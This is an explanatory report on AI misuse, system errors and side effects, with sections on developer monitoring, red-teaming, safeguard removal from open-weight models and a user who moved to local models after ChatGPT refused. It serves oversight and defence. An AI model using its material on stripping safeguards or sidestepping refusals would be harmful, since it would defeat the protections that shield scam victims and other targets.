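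The second link is access. A developer can verify customers' identities, check them against lists of known scammers and close the accounts of those who break the rules. It can also stage access, opening a model to a small group first and widening the group as evidence accumulates. Shah and colleagues propose reserving dangerous capabilities for vetted users and approved purposes. In the Poipet case, OpenAI banned the accounts and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. The first tip came from WhatsApp, as IT之家 reports, and OpenAI passed information to other companies. Such cooperation matters because each company sees only part of a scam.

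Limits on capability can start with the training data. OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the data for its image generator DALL-E 2, which made the model worse at producing such pictures. Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, or add filters that check requests and outputs. Early filters were crude, and Anderljung and Hazell found that DALL-E 2 rejected a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Monitoring is less restrictive because the developer lets most requests through and looks for suspicious patterns of use.

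The remaining measures protect the target, and they can work even if nobody knows which model the wrongdoer used. In 2019 a Harvard student used the language model GPT-2 to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Officials took them seriously until the student explained. The US government's comment portal later added tests to tell people from bots. Liability rules can also encourage protection. US law lets credit card holders dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in stopping fraud.

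### Harm by design and misuse of ordinary systems

The nudify app is harmful by design, while the scammers misuse a chatbot whose developer can help stop them. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) compares a system built for harm to a weapon and a general-purpose system to a hammer, which people can also use to hurt someone.

For nudify apps, oversight should first aim to stop the developer. Identity checks and staged access would make little sense because these apps have hardly any legitimate users. Anderljung and Hazell discuss one such app, DeepNude, and argue that if a system does more harm than good, it is an advantage that a restriction may make it worthless. Hoffmann likewise recommends prohibition where society finds the intended harm unacceptable. Some jurisdictions have passed laws against the images these apps produce or the software itself.

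The harm is widespread enough to justify this. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had made fake intimate images of them. The vast majority of nudify apps explicitly target women, and schools have reported pupils using them on classmates. Telling viewers that an image is fake does not solve the problem, because the image can still humiliate the person in it.

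A ban on nudify apps would not cover general image generators. Bengio and colleagues describe filtering sexual images out of the training data as an emerging and effective way to make such pictures harder to produce with these generators.

Not every system with a harmful design should be banned, either. Hoffmann includes accusations that the online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India rigged their search results to favour their own products. Shoppers need a search function, so a competition authority should make the company remove any bias. For systems that militaries use to cause harm intentionally, Hoffmann recommends clear rules on when to use them, named people who answer for each decision, and an independent body with the power to investigate.

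People can also misuse ordinary systems without having accounts that the operator could close. Hoffmann describes how antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller", so that Google's image search returned them for that phrase. The groups didn't need Google's permission to publish web pages, so Google could act only on its ranking of the results.

### Assessing misuse potential

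Before restricting a system, a developer or regulator needs to know how much it would help a wrongdoer. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) proposes assessing this in three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use.

Plausibility is whether a system can do the harmful task at all. Developers usually test this by red-teaming, in which people act as adversaries and look for dangerous capabilities. A company's own staff know the model best, but they may know little about subjects such as pathogens and may feel pressure to play down a risk that would delay a product. Outside contractors bring other expertise but usually have to sign confidentiality agreements. Goldstein and Sastry therefore consider having an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, oversee the work.

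A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out. Later improvements may also close a small gap. Goldstein and Sastry suggest a safety margin, so that testers treat a near miss as a sign that the misuse is plausible. Shah and colleagues build a similar test into what they call a safety case, a structured argument that a model's misuse risk is tolerably low. The developer chooses tasks that closely track the skills needed for severe harm. Poor results support the claim that the model lacks the dangerous capability. If the model does well, the developer must instead show that its safeguards are good enough.

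Performance covers how well the system does the task, how reliably and at what cost, and how it compares with the wrongdoer's other options. This last comparison gives the marginal risk, which is the danger a system adds to that from existing means, and it can change the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment with 8,221 participants in which AI-written propaganda raised agreement with its claims by 21.2 percentage points, while real covert propaganda written by people raised it by 23 points. The AI text was no more persuasive, but a propagandist could produce far more of it for the same money. An automated system for sending phishing messages on Twitter had a similar advantage in 2018. In a small experiment, people clicked on its links about as often as on those from a human, but it worked much faster.

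Biological weapons are harder to assess. One recent model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures, according to Bengio and colleagues. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Some experts reply that a novice would still need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. An uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet, could settle the matter, but a realistic one could break the law or international treaties. Researchers therefore study harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and the results leave much room for disagreement about real weapons.

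Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. If each developer compares its new model only with those already available, every release can look acceptable while the total danger grows. Suppose five successive releases each increased successful fraud by 10%. Fraud would then be 61% higher than before the first release. A regulator should therefore compare new models with those available at a fixed earlier date as well as with their immediate predecessors.

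### Evidence of actual misuse

The third stage, observed use, covers what people do with a system in practice. The evidence is strongest for fraud, fake intimate images and help with cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues report documented cases of executives authorising transfers of millions to fraudsters who used cloned voices or fake video. In one study, listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. Embarrassed victims often stay silent, and nobody has reliable figures for the total damage.

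Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. One developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used AI to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, and that people stepped in only for critical decisions. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that an AI system had carried out entirely on its own. They could not say whether AI had made attacks more frequent or severe, because better detection would also raise the number of recorded attacks.

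AI systems can change people's political opinions in experiments, but investigations by AI companies have found little sign that the public widely shares AI-generated propaganda. Only around 1% of the content that social media users see flagged as misleading is classified as AI-generated. Persuasion is harder outside an experiment because a propagandist first has to get people's attention, and those people also hear from the other side.

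OpenAI's own investigations during 2026 help to explain this gap. In its February report, the company describes posts that came from the same batch of AI-generated text. Some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none, and the popularity of the accounts that posted them was probably a main reason. Targeted advertising seems to have mattered just as much to the escort-service scam. Later cases fit the same pattern:

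- In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts, likely from China. One generated comments and images that blamed AI data centres for rising household electricity prices.
- In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a fake Israel-based think tank with a "sovereignty" index that flattered Russia. The campaign was elaborate but appears to have reached relatively small audiences.
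- In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered a Russian operation and an Iranian one that used invented journalists. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russians set up a research centre in Latin America and hired local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what it published was those employees' own research.

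AI often did the office work in these operations. The escort-service scammers used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, analyse accounts and write daily reports on how much money they might extract from each victim. One user asked for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation. Scammers also rely on other technology. CNA's *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) reports on an investigation which found that products from American companies power the scam industry, including in Southeast Asia.

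This evidence has limits. OpenAI learned about the scams mainly from what the scammers typed. Their messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. A developer also sees little of what its former customers do. In one case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user's later status reports described the use of other AI models on local computers and suggested that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT's help, so the refusal doesn't seem to have protected the target.

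### The trade-off between misuse and use

Almost any measure against misuse also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel (2025), in *Protecting society from AI misuse*, the journal version of the earlier study, argue that some targeted restrictions on capabilities will be justified all the same. The 2023 version expresses the trade-off as the product of two ratios:

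Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a legitimate use)

Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught legitimate use)

Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm that a measure prevents, divided by the legitimate value that it destroys. A result above 1 favours the measure, before counting what it costs to run. A ban suits nudify apps because nearly all of their uses are harmful, which makes the first ratio high. A poor detector can make things worse because the second ratio is low. An early OpenAI tool for recognising AI-written text caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, so it was only about three times as likely to flag AI-written text as human writing.

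The numbers are hard to obtain, especially the value of ordinary use. Some benefits also reach people who never use the system. For example, if a developer shuts out academics for fear of misuse, society loses their scrutiny of the model. Reducing misuse can have wide benefits too. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in fighting it, which would make email much less useful.

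Measures late in the chain usually affect fewer innocent people, because more of the facts are available by then. A question about how to break into a network could come from a criminal or from the person who defends it. Once someone has broken in, it is much easier to tell the two apart. Waiting is reasonable if the victim can recover the loss, but not if the harm would be catastrophic.

### Illustration: one monitor and a million requests

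The figures in this example are invented. A developer receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its monitor catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |
| All requests | about 5,100 | about 994,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the roughly 5,100 flagged requests (under 2%) are malicious. The monitor is 190 times as likely to flag a malicious request as a legitimate one, but legitimate requests outnumber malicious ones by about 10,000 to 1, so even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

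If the developer automatically blocked everything the monitor flagged, it would turn away about 53 legitimate requests for each malicious one. By the formula above, this policy would be worthwhile only if the average misuse did more than 53 times as much harm as the average legitimate request did good. That could easily be true of requests for help with a biological weapon, but it is much less likely for slightly suspicious marketing emails.

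A flag should therefore start an inquiry, and a person should normally look at the evidence before the developer closes an account or calls the police. The review has to be practical, since 5,100 requests at five minutes each would take 425 hours. Reviewers can also easily become careless, because one who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 98% of the time. The developer could check for this by mixing in cases whose answers it already knows. It should also send reviewers the potentially most serious cases first.

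Reviewing accounts instead of single requests would reduce the workload. Anderljung and Hazell suggest measuring behaviour across many outputs, since someone who repeatedly produces suspicious material is more likely to be misusing the system. Suppose the million requests come from 50,000 accounts with 20 requests each, and five of those accounts sent all the malicious ones. If reviewers examine only accounts with at least three flags, they will almost certainly see all five malicious accounts, along with about seven innocent ones, so roughly 40% of the accounts they review would be malicious.

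This result assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent, which is too optimistic. A security researcher whose normal work resembles an attack would trigger the monitor repeatedly. The developer should give such people a way to explain themselves, or vet them in advance. Counting by account also requires some confidence that one account represents one person, so identity checks make monitoring more useful.

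### Whether safety is a property of the model

In a March 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued more broadly that defences should sit mainly outside the model, because whether an output is harmful depends on context that the model usually lacks. A request for a persuasive email, for example, could come from a marketer or a fraudster, and the model has no way to distinguish them. A developer who tries to solve this inside the model has to choose between refusing many honest customers and helping some criminals. An email provider is better placed to catch fraud, because it can see who sent the message, how many people received it and where the links lead.

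François and colleagues, including Kapoor, cite the essay to support the view that safety belongs to whole systems at least as much as to models. OpenAI's February report contains a good example. Scammers posing as lawyers promised to recover fraud victims' money, then charged them fees in advance. They used ChatGPT for some plainly suspicious tasks, such as making a fake bar association card, but most often to translate messages. A polite sentence about a consultation fee is harmless in itself. It became part of a fraud because the law firm did not exist, which the victim or a state bar could detect more easily than the model could.

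Anderljung and Hazell agree that developers often lack the context to judge an output and that it would be hard to stop a model from writing phishing emails without interfering with honest ones. But they argue that some capabilities are dangerous enough to restrict at the source. The case for restriction is strongest when later defences would not work well enough, the possible harm is very large, and few legitimate users would be affected. They compare this to nuclear weapons, which states try to keep from spreading because a nuclear attack is so hard to defend against.

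Anderljung and Hazell's closest AI example is a drug-discovery model that two researchers used in 2021 to look for toxic molecules. Within hours it had listed more than 40,000, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. Context adds little here, since few people need such a list and those who do could apply for approval. Even so, Anderljung and Hazell think controls outside the model probably matter more, such as requiring custom chemical manufacturers to screen orders.

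The disagreement is therefore narrower than the essay's title suggests. Email, translation and most computer code can be used for innocent or criminal purposes, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the main defences against their misuse belong outside the model. Fake naked images of real people and new chemical weapons would rarely be harmless, so restricting the capability to produce them makes sense. Developers can also use context beyond a single request. In the Poipet case, OpenAI had a tip from WhatsApp and could look across a group of coordinated accounts.

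### Openly released weights

A developer can no longer control access to a model or monitor its use after publishing the model's weights, the numerical values learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download the model and run it on their own computer, where the developer cannot identify users, close their accounts or see their requests. The million-request calculation no longer applies, because there is no central place to run the monitor.

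Limits on capability are only partly effective once a model's weights are open. Bengio and colleagues explain that users can remove the safeguards of an open-weight model more easily than those of a closed one. Filtering harmful material out of the training data is more durable, because the model never learns it. In one comparison, filtering resisted later retraining for harmful purposes ten times as well as defences that developers had added after training. But the filter may also remove knowledge that honest users need.

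The release does not affect deterrence or protection of the target, and both become more important. If a pupil makes a fake image of a classmate with software on a laptop, the school can still discipline the pupil and platforms can remove the image. A bank can question a suspicious transfer whichever model wrote the messages that led to it. Websites that host models can also take down versions altered for harmful purposes. This discourages casual users, although copies may remain elsewhere.

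Open release also has benefits. Outside researchers can examine a model, hospitals can keep patient data on their own machines, and smaller communities can adapt a model to their languages. François and colleagues also point to computer security, where the US government's cybersecurity agency describes a general consensus that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers. The comparison fits nudify software less well, because publishing it doesn't give the person in the picture a comparable way to defend themselves.

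The balance therefore depends on the model and on what wrongdoers can already obtain. Bengio and colleagues say the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so restricting a closed model may do no more than delay misuse if an open one soon offers the same capability. That delay can still be valuable if banks, laboratories and platforms use it to strengthen their defences.

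Once a developer publishes a model, it can no longer control who has the model. Before then, it should test what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards, and it can give auditors full access or release the model to progressively larger groups. If it discovers a dangerous capability after publication, it can issue a warning and a safer version, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

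## Errors by the system and by the people supervising it

In a direct failure, a system makes a mistake and somebody acts on it. There is no wrongdoer for a developer to lock out or a court to deter. The people involved can prevent the harm by getting the output right or by noticing that it is wrong, but in the best-documented cases they did neither.

### How a system comes to give a wrong output

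Some errors begin with the specification, which sets out what the system should do. Code that follows a bad specification still gives bad answers. The Arkansas home-care survey, for instance, included a question about foot problems. According to the lawyer who challenged the programme, one assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee. The answer was literally true, but the question failed to capture what the state presumably wanted to know, and debugging the code would not have fixed that.

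A learned model can also go wrong because its training data do not resemble the people it will serve. Developers usually measure accuracy on examples they held back from training. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) points out that this assumes the training data and the real setting are alike, which is often false. A chatbot could score well on such a test and then fail customers who misspell words or write in a dialect, because the test examples have the same gap as the training data.

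An accurate model can become less accurate when conditions change, a problem known as drift. Suppose hospitals began sending patients home earlier. People who gave the same survey answers as before might now be sicker, and a model trained on older cases would assign them too little care. The risk is greater in open settings. Tan and colleagues compare a cleaning robot in an apartment with one in a park, which has to handle weather, seasons and rough ground.

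Programmers make mistakes when they turn a policy into code. In the mid-2000s, coders put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system, and IHPI reports that pregnant women were among those who were wrongly denied Medicaid.

### How the Arkansas error reached people's homes

The Arkansas Department of Human Services had used a computerised assessment since 2013, but only to decide who qualified for care. In January 2016 it began using a method called Resource Utilization Groups to set each person's hours of care. Federal officials had approved the new programme on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool. An assessor typed in a person's answers, and the software used about 60 of them to sort the person into a group, which determined their hours. For some people, scoring three instead of four on a single item meant losing dozens of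 hours a month.

The software vendor made two separate mistakes. It installed a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes, and it coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. Either mistake could put people in a group with too few hours of care. The state adopted the result, and caregivers' visits became shorter or stopped. The assessors, who could see what a person needed, no longer had the power to set the hours. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a division director and senior staff testified that the officials who had that power did not understand the calculation.

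The error surfaced in court, when the plaintiffs' lawyer asked the algorithm's designer to work out one woman's group from her assessment. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The error would have been easy to find earlier. More than 19% of results were wrong, so recalculating ten randomly chosen cases with the correct algorithm would have had about an 88% chance of revealing at least one error (1 − 0.81¹⁰).

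Even then, people disagreed about what counted as an error. The vendor accepted that it had coded cerebral palsy wrongly, but the designer later said that leaving out diabetes was not a mistake, because New York used the same version. Such a dispute is hard to settle without a written specification of which version the state meant to adopt.

The two mistakes probably don't explain all the cuts either. Tech Policy Press reports that the algorithm reduced hours for nearly half of the people on the programme, far more than the 19%. Many of them must have lost hours because the formula worked as designed, so correcting the code would not have helped them. The programme also had problems after the formula was no longer in use. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023) reports that three disabled people claimed the department had improperly reduced or ended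 home services, and that the department agreed to pay and to change its practices.

### Why a reviewer may not catch the error

Many deployers rely on a person to check the system's output. Hoffmann describes two biases that weaken this check. Automation bias is the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective and truthful than it is, so the reviewer doesn't look hard for mistakes. Anchoring means starting from the system's answer and staying close to it. An anchored reviewer may suspect that a score is too high but still correct it too little. For example, after a defendant won a shorter sentence on appeal, the judge admitted that a score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, had contributed to the harsher original sentence.

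Human review failed badly in the UK's English-test case. Immigrants had to prove their English, and many took a test run by the international testing organisation ETS. To catch people who had paid someone else to sit the test, ETS used voice recognition software that searched for the same voice on several recordings. If the software flagged a test, two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared it invalid.

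Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings. The reviewers declared more than half of these invalid and classed all the rest as questionable. The UK government then cancelled visas and began deportations.

A flag that applies to nearly everyone is almost worthless as evidence of cheating. Even if the software had caught every cheat, a flagged test-taker would have been only about 1.03 times as likely to have cheated as the average test-taker (1 ÷ 0.97). The reviewers therefore needed strong evidence from the recordings. Nobody outside ETS seems to know whether they had any training in comparing voices. Hoffmann's view that automation bias and anchoring influenced them is an inference. Requiring two signatures would have added little protection if both people started from the same flag.

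Some reviewers see the problem and still follow the system. A reviewer who overrides a score will take the blame alone if the decision turns out badly, while one who follows a wrong score can blame the software. The law adds to this pressure on doctors who use NarxCare, the opioid risk score. Many states require them to consult the program before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some states the police can see the data without a warrant.

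Other reviewers believe they have no right to disagree. The lawyer who challenged Idaho's home-care formula told IHPI's source that the people hearing appeals thought they lacked the authority and expertise to question the result. Employers can also pressure reviewers. In KFF Health News' *Attack of the Medicare Machines*, the journalist Bob Herman reports that some employees of the insurer UnitedHealth described a "moral crisis" over an algorithm they believed led to unfair denials of care.

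Supervision is harder still when the system acts first and the person only watches. People are bad at staying alert for long periods with nothing to do, and designers often make this worse. Hoffmann cites US investigations of crashes involving driver-assistance technology. Many found that the car had returned control to the driver less than one second before impact, which is too little time for a driver to respond, whatever their training.

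### Whether explanations and training improve review

Explaining a system's scores may not help reviewers catch its errors, even though a reviewer who knows why a system gave a score should be able to spot a bad reason. Hoffmann reports that explanations have made cognitive biases worse in some cases. She cites a 2021 experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants based on descriptions of patients. Some descriptions came with a model's recommendation, and the explanations varied. The recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices, as judged against an expert consensus. The clinicians made worse choices when a wrong recommendation came with a brief, easily understood explanation than when they had no recommendation.

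A likely reason is that a plausible explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing. An explanation is more useful if the reviewer can check it against something they know independently. An Arkansas assessor who saw "diabetes: not counted" next to a diabetic client's score would have had good reason to object. A list of the factors that most affected the score would not have shown that diabetes was left out.

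The results on training are mixed too. According to Hoffmann, people who know less about AI tend to rely on it more, but people who know more can distrust it excessively, which also lowered the accuracy of their decisions. These are associations between existing knowledge and behaviour, so they do not show what a training course would do, but they suggest that a general warning to be sceptical could replace one kind of error with another. Reviewers would probably benefit more from practising on the particular system, with quick feedback about when it was right.

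A deployer could also have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's recommendation, so that it cannot anchor them. This takes more work, since each case then needs a full human decision, but the deployer could do it for a random sample and measure how much the recommendation shifts people's judgements.

### Oversight before and after launch

Since review is unreliable, the deployer should try to find errors before anyone depends on the system. The Arkansas department, for example, could have run the new software on the previous year's assessments. For learned models, the test cases need to include the kinds of people who will use the service. A proposal from the Federation of American Scientists would require health organisations to disclose, before putting a system to consequential use, which populations its data came from and how well it works for subgroups.

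A test is useful only if somebody has decided what result would be good enough, and that depends on how the system will be used. As Tan and colleagues note, a slightly inaccurate essay-scoring system does little damage if it only gives feedback on homework, but in a national exam it could deprive a student of a university place. A standard should also set separate limits for mild and severe errors, because a system can have an acceptable average and still make a few disastrous errors. Hoffmann observes that there are few agreed standards for AI and that companies are much less likely to pay for expensive tests that the law doesn't require.

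After launch, the deployer should watch for drift by comparing incoming cases and the system's decisions with those from the testing period. Tracking how often reviewers overturn decisions also helps. If they normally overturn 2% of 500 decisions a month, or about ten, chance alone would produce 20 or more in fewer than one month in 200, so a month like that deserves an investigation. A steady rate is only mildly reassuring, because biased reviewers may overlook a new kind of error.

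Analysing decisions in bulk can reveal errors that no one would see in a single case. An ETS reviewer listening to one recording might reasonably have believed that the person had cheated. A manager who counted the flags would have seen, without any access to the code, that the software was accusing almost everyone. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, a commentary, cites an audit of Michigan's unemployment fraud system which found that 93% of its flags were wrong. A useful monthly report would give the share of cases flagged, the share overturned, and the figures for each reviewer and each group of people affected. Someone outside the team that runs the system should read it.

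The people affected by a decision are often the first to know that it is wrong, so they need a way to contest it. Hoffmann recommends that deployers set up complaint procedures with human review, because only people with enough resources can use the courts. The procedure must give the complainant reasons, and the reviewer needs the authority to change the result and access to the calculation behind it. Arkansas had appeals, but at one point, by the Legal Aid lawyer's count, only nine of the 196 people who appealed had won.

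The speed of appeals and lawsuits also matters. Ross and Herman, reporting on private Medicare plans that use algorithms, quote a New York hospice executive who said that appeals could last up to two and a half years, longer than some patients live. Families sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that its technology systematically denied nursing home care, but a judge did not order the company to hand over its internal documents on the subject until March 2026 (STAT, 2026).

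When a complaint succeeds, the deployer should also look for other people with the same problem. If a coding error gave one person with cerebral palsy too few hours of care, it did the same to many others, including those who never appealed.

### Worked example: Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026 Nolla Health, a start-up, announced that Utah had authorised its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes an app that calculates a severity score from pictures of the patient's face and their medical history. The pilot covers topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, and severe cases go to a doctor. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) relaxes certain rules for twelve months but does not endorse the product. Patients who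 suffer physical harm keep their remedies under any law the agreement does not waive.

Oversight loosens in stages, which Leib (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, sets out:

| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
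| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

Nolla can move to the next stage only with written approval from the state, at least 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, and no serious adverse events.

Suppose that the physicians find no errors at all. How much would this prove? Let p be the chance that a prescription is wrong, and assume that it is the same for every patient and that the cases are independent. The chance that n prescriptions in a row are all correct is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

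(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 100 correct prescriptions, Utah could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 3%. After 500, the limit would be about 0.6%. The true rate could be much lower than either limit.

Nolla's target of 95% agreement is less strict than requiring no disagreements. It allows five in the first 100 cases, which would be compatible with a long-run disagreement rate as high as about 10%. With 25 disagreements in 500 cases, the upper limit is about 7%. Not every disagreement is an error by the AI, since two good doctors may prefer different creams. The 3/n rule applies more directly to serious adverse events, because the pilot requires zero of them.

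The staged review is weak protection against rare, severe errors. If one prescription in 1,000 caused serious harm, the pilot would still have a 61% chance of getting through 500 patients without a single case. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without serious harm. In the third stage, any particular mistake has only a one in ten chance of being included in the monthly sample, unless the patient reports a side effect or the case is escalated. These limits are more acceptable for acne, which the company can fairly call a low-risk condition. The same number of cases would be much less reassuring for a heart drug.

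The calculation also assumes that the physicians recognise every error. If they caught only half, finding no errors in 500 cases would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.2%, instead of 0.6%. They may miss errors because the AI's proposal anchors their judgement, or because a photograph does not show something that an examination would. A second physician looking at the same photograph would be little help with the latter problem. Utah could test for both problems by having physicians prescribe for some patients before seeing the AI's choice and examine a few patients in person.

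Finally, early customers of a new app could be younger or healthier than later ones, and the error rate can be low overall but high in a small group. If 20 of the first 100 patients had dark skin and all 20 received correct prescriptions, the error rate for people with dark skin could still be as high as 14%. The state should therefore look at groups separately and sample more heavily from the smaller ones. If Nolla changes the model, the earlier cases become weak evidence about the new version, and the count should start again.

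Utah's earlier pilot raises the same problems on a larger scale. In it, Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If all 1,250 cases were correct, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate would be 0.24%. But the pilot covers 192 drugs, an average of six or seven patients for each, so the reviewers could easily miss an error that affected only one drug.

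TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians agreed with most of the AI's renewal recommendations in the pilot's first five months. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that none of the reported incidents ranked above "minor-to-moderate risk". This is mildly encouraging, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state has begun an independent review, which could show whether outside doctors find errors that the company's doctors missed.

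## Harmful side effects of systems that work as designed

A system that never made a mistake could still do harm. Its goal might leave out the interests of some people it affects, it might draw staff away from other work, or its results might distort the data it learns from later. These are second-order effects, and testing for errors will not find them. Tan and colleagues use "second-order risks" differently, to mean the real-world consequences of a system's failures, so a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match would count under their definition but not under this one.

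### An objective that leaves people out

*Working Anything but 9 to 5* (The New York Times, 2014) reports that Starbucks scheduled 130,000 baristas with Kronos software that matched shifts to expected customers. The software gave no weight to stable hours. When it cut a shift because the forecast was low, the worker lost the wages Starbucks saved, perhaps after paying for childcare.

A barista in San Diego, a single mother of a four-year-old, rarely learned her schedule more than three days before the week began. Over one holiday weekend she had to work until 11 p.m. on Friday, start again at 4 a.m. on Saturday and be back at 5 a.m. on Sunday. She had put her degree on hold because she could not commit to classes. She was afraid that if she asked for steadier hours she would get fewer of them, so the company could easily have mistaken her silence for consent. Companies that use scheduling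 software often pay managers according to how efficiently they staff their stores, which gives managers little reason to overrule it.

An invented example shows how a small saving can cause a lot of disruption. Four baristas normally work 30 hours a week each at $10 an hour, which costs the store $1,200. The software calculates that 116 hours would be enough next week and assigns them 18, 36, 24 and 38 hours. The store saves $40, and one worker loses 40% of her pay. Suppose the software also counts a cost of $2 for every hour by which someone's week changes. The changes add up to 32 hours, so the new schedule costs $1,160 + $64 = $1,224, and the software keeps the old one. This is easy to program, but it is hard to decide what an hour of disruption is worth, and the workers should have a say in that.

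Starbucks responded to the article within a day by promising to post schedules a week ahead and make the software more flexible, according to Marketplace's *Starbucks brews changes to its scheduling algorithm* (2014). A year later, about half of roughly 200 baristas in a survey still got less than a week's notice, according to CBS News' *Is Starbucks shortchanging its baristas?*. The survey was small, but it suggests that many stores did not keep the promise.

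Steadier schedules may not cost a company money. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* describes a randomised experiment in 28 Gap clothing stores, 19 of which introduced measures such as fixed start and end times and the same shifts each week. Productivity rose by 5.1%, with sales up 3.3% and a saving of 1.8% on labour, because staff worked harder and were late less often. The stores had agreed to take part, so others might gain less. Software that counts only wages and predicted customers would not account for these benefits or for the harm to workers.

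### A system that changes the work around it

ShotSpotter uses microphones on buildings and streetlights to detect gunfire. An algorithm classifies each sound, a company employee checks it, and the police send officers to the location. The system appeals to cities because residents report only about 12% of gunfire. Chicago introduced it in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018.

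*The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2024) examines how gunfire alerts in Chicago affected people who called 911 about other emergencies. The alerts led to about 70 dispatches a day, roughly doubling the number of gunfire reports that needed a rapid response. Each dispatch occupied an average of more than three officers for about 20 minutes, which adds up to about 75 hours of police time a day, or more than nine eight-hour shifts. Chicago gave every alert the same top priority as a life-threatening 911 call and used the same officers for both, so callers increasingly had to wait for an officer to become free.

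Because the districts received the system at different times, the researchers could compare the change in each district with the change in places that did not yet have it. They found that dispatchers took about a minute longer (23%) to find an officer for a top-priority call, and officers arrived about two minutes later (13%). The chance of an arrest fell by 9%. The delays were longer on days with fewer officers on duty and at times of day with more alerts, which is consistent with the alerts using up police time. The researchers found little evidence that the system reduced gun violence.

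The result for dispatch times is more reliable than the result for arrival times, because about 45% of the arrival times were missing. Chicago also opened new police support centres around the time it introduced the detectors, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of either.

These delays would have occurred even if every alert had been genuine. If many were false, the case would also involve direct failure. The company reports 97% accuracy, but nobody has independently tested this. Officers spent about 20 minutes on an alert, compared with about 65 on a gun-related 911 call, perhaps because they found less when they responded to alerts. Chicago could have reduced the delays without changing the software, by hiring more officers or by giving alerts a lower priority when nobody had called for help. Topper and Ferrazares recommend that police departments check whether they have enough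 staff before adopting such a system.

### Outputs that become the next round of data

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to decide where to send patrols. One well-known product, PredPol, is based on the assumption that each crime, like an earthquake, makes others nearby more likely for a while. The records include incidents that residents report and incidents that officers discover on patrol. The software influences the second kind, because officers can only discover crime where it sends them.

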